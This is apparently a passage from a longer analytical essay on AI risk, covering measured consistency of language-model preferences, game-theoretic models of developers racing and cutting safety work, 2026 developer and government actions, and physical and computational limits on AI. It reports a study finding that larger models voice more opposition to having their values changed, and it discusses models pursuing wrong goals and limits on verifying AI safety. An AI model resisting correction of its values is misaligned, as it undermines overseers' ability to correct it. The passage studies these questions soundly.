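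Grace also doubts that an inconsistent system would reliably fix itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to that of pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

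The household robot example is convincing as long as the house stays much the same. Like the driver who memorized the turns, the robot depends on its surroundings not changing much, and the list of rules needed for scientific research or running a company would be hopelessly long. So advanced AI would probably have to plan, but Grace's objection still applies to how widely it would plan. A system could make elaborate plans to increase a shop's profits and never consider taking over the government, because nothing in its training made it treat that as part of the job.

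### Measuring consistency in current models

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent AI systems are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeating each question and swapping the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

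Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)]/√[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 1/2, for example, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, the largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

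Consistent answers don't have to come from goals, though. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would never have circular preferences. A more relevant test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. That connects their preferences to their other answers, but it doesn't show that they would act on those answers.

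Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which gives some support to the bias toward keeping one's goals. However, Mazeika and colleagues found no sign in these results that models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, which counts against assuming that consistent models will want to dominate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in a consistent way. They split a model's error into two parts:

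error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, the squared error is 4, all of it from bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the average squared error is also 4, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", so a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal should score low on it.

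Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But the share was also larger in longer attempts than in shorter ones at the same science question or repair, though accuracy differed little.

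Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

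RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it almost never failed. In replies to the post, members of the team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. They defended the measurements, arguing that companies work to reduce total error rather than the share due to bias or variance, so it is still an open question what the remaining failures look like. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the result reflects the questions rather than the models.

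The two studies are compatible, since a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still fail erratically in a long task. Both results concern models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for later systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* has another limitation, which Hägele and colleagues point out. In their view, the objectives the models were trained on did not differ meaningfully from what people wanted on these tasks. If developers train a more capable model toward a badly chosen objective, both the scatter and the failure to learn that objective could shrink toward zero, and most of the remaining error would then come from the objective itself.

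## Incentives and races among AI developers

Nobody knows what an advanced AI would want, but we know something about what the companies trying to build one want. If each would gain by finishing before the others, and safety work slows it down, we might predict that they will neglect safety. We can make this prediction without a precedent such as the nuclear arms race, by listing each developer's options and what each combination of choices would be worth to it.

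### Two payoff tables

Suppose developers A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, which goes to whoever finishes first. If both do careful safety work, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. A developer that cuts its safety work always finishes before a careful one, but its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If only one cuts safety work, it can expect 70 and its rival gets 0. If both cut it, each has an even chance of winning and the 30% risk remains, so each can expect 35. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

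| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| A cuts safety | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by cutting instead of 50. If B cuts, A gets 35 by cutting instead of 0. So A does better by cutting regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. If both cut, they get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

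Now suppose that when only one developer cuts safety, buyers trust it less because they can compare it with its careful rival. Its payoff falls from 70 to 40, and nothing else changes.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A cuts safety | 40, 0 | 35, 35 |

Whether both are careful or both cut, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable. This is a coordination problem, and what A should do depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 50*p* and cutting is worth 40*p* + 35(1 − *p*). Being careful is better only if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%.

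### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also reduce safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

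A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to *μ*, so skill matters more when *μ* is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score in the race, which is a small advantage if *μ* is 10 and a decisive one if *μ* is 0.1.

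The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting an equally safe rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

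*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, where a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level equal to *μ* divided by the number of teams times their enmity. If the result is 1 or more, every team is completely safe. Here *μ* is the importance of capability relative to safety in determining who wins, and enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 1/2, they take full precautions, because neither minds losing enough to cut safety.

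If every team knows every capability, the safety level *s* that the leader can choose without being challenged depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to compete if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below 0.3 to avoid giving the second team a reason to compete.

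The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the chance of disaster usually rises with more teams, more enmity, and more knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. However, if each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

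### Models in which developers slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

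Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if it also brings a constant hazard of more than 5% a year, both firms would earn more by slowing down together.

Developers might still race. Fudenberg and Koh proved that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard, as cutting and caution are in the coordination problem above. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when it is high. Faster safety research favors pacing, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

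Their result about information is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing is harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close gives teams a reason to cut safety when they choose only once. If firms can keep adjusting, they can speed up when they see a rival do so, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up first.

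*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that fear of coming second drives the race because the harm from a catastrophe appears in every developer's payoff and cancels out. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. If B is going to cut safety, raising the risk of disaster from 30% to 90% lowers A's payoff from cutting to 5, which is still better than the 0 it would get by staying careful. But if B is careful, the same 90% risk makes cutting worth only 10 to A, compared with 50 for staying careful. A shared danger can therefore restrain a developer that expects its rival to be careful, but not one that is sure its rival will cut safety.

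The incentive to race also depends on how much worse it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, so *W* has the same role as enmity. The smaller *W* is, the less a country gains by taking risks to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the risk of catastrophe as three companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they devote to making AI more capable would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

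However, the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to go that fast. The model is more informative about policies. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than under a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but real companies publish late and keep some research private.

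### Where the payoffs come from

Each equilibrium follows from its model's assumptions, so the proofs would hold even if there had never been an arms race. Without those precedents, it is harder to justify the choice of payoffs and players, or the use of the word "race".

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which makes it important to come first. If someone believes this only because the first country with an atomic bomb gained a great advantage, they are relying on a hidden analogy. Economic models of patent races, on which Gan builds, can also bring in a hidden analogy. A patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude others, but we would need a separate reason to expect the first developer of advanced AI to shut out the rest. How long it could stay ahead also depends on bottlenecks in production.

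So far, coming first has not decided the race among AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but by September 2026 its rival Anthropic was winning, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). This is evidence against a winner-take-all payoff for present AI. Advanced AI might be different, especially if the leader could use it to build the next system before anyone else could catch up. Research on AI's contribution to AI development can support the case for this mechanism without an analogy to nuclear weapons.

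The word "race" also suggests a single finish line. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Until these questions are answered, we can't assign a payoff to coming second.

The models also assume that players calculate what is in their interest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a player who chose safe development earned 1.0 in a round if the opponent also chose safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose unsafe. A player who chose unsafe development earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe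 one. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's own risk, which took effect only later.

Falling behind drove the players to choose unsafe development. If they had been calculating their expected payoffs, higher risk should have made them more careful, but the data did not support that prediction, or a role for their attitudes to risk. The players were not company directors, but the result gives reason to doubt that developers would respond to danger as smoothly as the equations imply.

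Companies may care about more than profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took into account the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### What developers and governments have done

Under weak or middle rejection, we can check these assumptions against what companies and governments do now. We can examine published safety commitments, the timing of new models and official statements about rivals.

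Some evidence is consistent with a race to develop AI. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2025, the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026, President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reported. Soon afterwards, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

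Development has also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the work. That could happen without any rivals, so the speedup is weaker evidence of a race than it seems.

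Other events in 2026 are hard to explain as a race. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Under his plan, limits on speed would need the cooperation of other companies, and eventually of other countries.

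On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait between training each new frontier model and using it in research to make future models more capable. On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

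We can't infer which payoff table is right from calls for a common rule. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers would prefer a rule that binds them both, since the payoff is 50 if both are cautious and only 35 if both cut corners. A developer slowing down alone is better evidence that the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game it would lose by slowing down whatever its rival did.

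*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the length of Anthropic's pause "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though many things move a share price. If customers and investors reward caution, a careful developer's payoff is higher than in the prisoner's dilemma.

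*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes something similar in hiring. Amodei says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It would reduce what a developer gains by cutting safety when others don't, which is the incentive behind the coordination problem. But he also says that the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

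Anthropic also seems willing to do more for safety if its rivals do the same. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own. OpenAI's 2025 clause also depended on what others did. Developers that behave this way are not acting as if cutting safety were always best. But some readers quoted by InfoQ suspected that both companies wanted rules to shield them from competitors, and their conduct over a few months can't rule that out.

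Governments have so far done little to bind all AI developers. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step less consistent with a race.

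### Whether talk of a race creates one

Talk can decide the outcome of the coordination problem, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer cuts safety whatever it expects from the other. Suppose that in the coordination problem A is 90% confident that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 45 to A, and cutting safety is worth 39.5. If warnings about B reduce A's confidence to 60%, the figures become 30 and 38, so A cuts safety. Once B expects this, it cuts safety too, and the warnings come true even if B had meant to be careful.

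*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar objection to Anthropic, arguing that it has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, and that this induces others to race toward superintelligence.

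The usual reply is that the rival is already racing. An example is *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), and Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If B will certainly cut safety, A gets 0 by being careful and 35 by cutting safety too, whatever language A uses. Even Bauschard, who criticizes the race narrative, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

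That reply is strongest against stopping altogether. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up only part of a lead close to that range, but it could erase a much shorter one. The reply also depends on what China would do if American companies slowed down, which we can't infer from American statements about China. Outside evaluators working within the companies, and some equivalent that both countries accept, would give each side evidence about the other's conduct.

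## Physical, computational and economic limits

The laws of physics apply to any AI, however little it resembles anything before it, though we can't use them to predict what an AI would want. The most certain limits still leave enormous room for AI to become more capable, and the limits that might matter soon depend on estimates. Together, they give only weak support to the hope that such limits will keep advanced AI manageable.

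### Heat, speed and distance

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A data center that uses one gigawatt could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second at that temperature. Experimenters verified the limit in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

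Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that resetting a bit produces heat because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the difference between the two possible earlier states must be preserved elsewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules.

Landauer's minimum is the least heat that erasing a bit can release, and erasing is only part of computing. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so it loses no information and in principle need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) finds that erasing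 bits quickly releases more heat than Landauer's minimum.

A leading AI chip in 2026 performs about 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second on one or two kilowatts, or very roughly 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 35 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could still become about 35,000 times more efficient, which is about 15 doublings.

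Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computation. A system with average energy *E* can do at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, *E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Such a computer could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors wouldn't raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

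A one-kilogram chip built with 2026 technology would have to double in speed more than a hundred times to reach Lloyd's limit. Lloyd explains that ordinary computers fall so far short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. The actual limit may be lower, since *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that a realistic bound also depends on how densely a computer stores information and how fast it can move it.

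The third physical limit is the speed of light, *c*, about 3 × 10⁸ meters a second. A signal takes at least *d*/*c* to cover a distance *d*. Crossing a one-kilometer data center takes 3.3 microseconds, during which a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 10,000 cycles. Traveling 20,000 kilometers to the other side of the Earth takes 67 milliseconds, or 200 million cycles. An AI spread over the whole planet would have to do much of its computing locally, but its parts could still exchange messages faster than a person can react to a sound.

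Weak and middle rejection both keep these laws, which imply that an AI can't go on improving its own hardware forever. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* points out that once a computer reaches the fundamental limits, no one could build a faster one, but that reaching those limits could take a decade, a century or a millennium. So exponential growth in computing must end, but we can't predict from this whether it will end before advanced AI arrives.

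### Problems that may have no fast solution

Better hardware helps little with a problem whose difficulty grows too quickly as its size increases. Complexity theorists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this kind of search, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The conjecture that no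 such method exists is known as P ≠ NP.

If P ≠ NP, no AI can solve every problem of this kind quickly, however intelligent it is. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but Fortnow believes it and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that it's true.

In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted another widely used assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, all hold. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows like 2 to the power *cn*, for some constant *c* above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove assumptions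 like the strong form of this hypothesis, but the models refuted even the weaker form. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for which this exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

Theorists had derived many other limits from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and those limits have now lost their support, but almost nothing has changed in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

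Some limits have proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result is about two functions of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with no minus signs in the permanent. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but calculating permanents takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

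Anthropic's lower bound for an *n* × *n* grid is 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) operations, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 grid would be about 3 million operations, which any laptop could do in a moment. The best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof establishes that the number of operations needed eventually outgrows every polynomial, but its bound is far below what any known method uses. The proof also covers only calculations built from addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such calculations could be much weaker than ordinary computing, and that the proof provides no technique for settling P versus NP.

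A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, also from November 2026, limits what an AI could gain from quantum computers. For a yes-or-no question about data with no special structure, an ordinary computer can match a quantum one on most inputs by reading at most polynomially more of the data. This rules out exponential savings in reading, but not for data with hidden patterns, like the repeating sequences that quantum computers can use to factor large numbers. The result applies to the amount of data read, not to computing time.

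That same month OpenAI settled an old question about linear programming. Linear programming means choosing quantities to get the best total within fixed limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make from its flour and oven time. Computers could already do this in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. The open question was whether a method could avoid that growth (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*), and OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm does. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, lists another advance, a polynomial-time method for finding the best strategy in a class of two-player games that involve chance.

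In early October, decades of work had failed to find a faster method for these problems, but one had been found by December. A proved lower bound holds for any AI, but people's failure to find a fast method is only weak evidence that a better mathematician couldn't find one.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these results are about the worst case. They show that every method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not be ones that matter in practice.

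The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is an example. The textbook version walks from corner to corner of the many-sided shape defined by the constraints. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which implies that on some shapes even the shortest route between two corners is too long to walk in polynomial time. But Huiberts reports that the smallest such shape in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real simplex programs also use tricks such as shifting the constraints slightly, and Huiberts had already helped to prove that a version with shifted constraints runs in polynomial time.

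An AI could plan a delivery company's routes without solving every possible routing problem. It would need to handle only that company's routes, and a route 1% longer than the best would usually be good enough. Lance Fortnow accepts that even if P ≠ NP, programs could work fine on the problems people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he asks what, apart from breaking codes, a proof that P = NP would let anyone do that they can't do today.

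Codes are the exception because they have to be hard to break in nearly every case. A code that resisted attack for only one key in a million would be useless. If modern codes are as strong as cryptographers believe, an AI couldn't read encrypted messages just by thinking harder, though it might steal the key. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that the codes are that strong, because it would guarantee only that some cases are hard.

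### Is checking an AI's safety intractable?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that complexity theory rules out reliable checks on powerful AI. Yao counts a system as safe only if no possible input makes it cause a catastrophe, so a proof of safety has to cover every input, though one harmful input is enough to disprove it. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of just 300 bits (about 38 characters of text), too many to test one by one. Yao claims that proving safety is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

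The argument uses no past cases, so it passes the removal test. Its conclusion is still weaker than it sounds. The problem is believed, but not proved, to be hard, since it would have a polynomial-time solution if P equaled NP. More importantly, the claim is about a method that could check any system, while developers only need to check the one they build. Suppose the last part of a drug pump reduces any dose above 5 milligrams to 5. An engineer can inspect that part to prove that the pump never gives a larger dose, however complicated the AI requesting the doses is.

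This works because the harm is easy to define. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule against manipulating people, and that problem is separate from the problem of having too many inputs to check.

Developers could also settle for statistical evidence. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. Yao would object that this is far too lax for a catastrophe, and sets the acceptable error at one in a billion or less. Showing that by random testing would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, and an attacker wouldn't choose inputs at random. So it is hard to certify an arbitrary system by testing alone. But one option Yao leaves open is to restrict AI systems enough that people can still verify them, which concedes that some systems can be checked.

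### Does a brilliant reasoner still need experiments?

An AI might be limited by what it knows rather than how well it thinks. Luuk (2026) argues for this view in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Archimedes was perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, but he didn't discover relativity, the normal distribution or a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Luuk says this is because he lacked the knowledge that people accumulated over the next two thousand years, and that a lack of knowledge would limit a superintelligent AI in the same way.

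This analogy from Archimedes to AI conflates knowledge that requires experiments with knowledge that requires only reasoning. Archimedes couldn't have worked out the speed of light by reasoning alone, but a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no experiments. He lacked the centuries of other people's reasoning that led to the proof, but a fast enough AI might do that reasoning itself. Luuk grants that mathematics is an exception.

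We can make the case for experiments without Archimedes. Suppose that theories A and B give the same probability to all the evidence *E* collected so far. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | *E*)/P(B | *E*) = [P(*E* | A)/P(*E* | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)].

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the evidence leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. A reasoner might prefer A because it is simpler, but more thinking about *E* can't provide evidence that *E* doesn't contain. Narrowing down a list of theories also takes a minimum number of experiments. In the worst case, a yes-or-no result eliminates at most half of the remaining theories, so getting from 1,000 theories to one takes at least ten results.

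That argument holds for any intelligence, but it doesn't establish how many questions the existing evidence leaves open. People may have overlooked a great deal in data they already have. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a relevant test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Astronomers knew by 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, but an unseen planet near the Sun might have explained the shift just as well as a new theory of gravity.

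If a system passed, we would know that at least one major discovery needed little beyond the data of its time. We couldn't conclude the same about most discoveries, since general relativity is famous partly because Einstein reached it mainly by reasoning. The system would also have to recognize that its theory was better than rival theories, and physicists waited for the 1919 eclipse to see starlight bend as predicted. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a better system might succeed. But unlike the story of Archimedes, the test would measure an AI, and someone who accepts only weak rejection could use the result as evidence about later systems.

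Luuk also tries to calculate how much intelligence could speed up research. In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of hypotheses are productive, the chance of a productive choice is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

A researcher with a *β* of 0.1 therefore succeeds 19% of the time when *r* is 0.1, while one with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and progresses 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1). Each test takes the same time regardless of who chooses it. In the simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer.

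The ninefold ceiling comes entirely from the choice of 0.1 and 0.9. If human scientists have a *β* of 0.001, the ceiling is 900-fold. In the model, the researcher also runs one test at a time, whereas an AI might run thousands in parallel or design quicker ones. Some tests still can't be hurried. Finding out directly whether a drug keeps patients well for five years takes five years. Software has no such delay, and Luuk accepts that an AI could learn very quickly in purely digital domains.

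### The slowest step

When a project has several steps, the ones AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 for analysis and programming and 10 for growing cells in a dish. Even if AI does the analysis and programming instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can be at most ten times as fast.

In general, let *p* be the share of the time that AI can speed up and *s* the factor by which it does so. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time, and the overall speedup is

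1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

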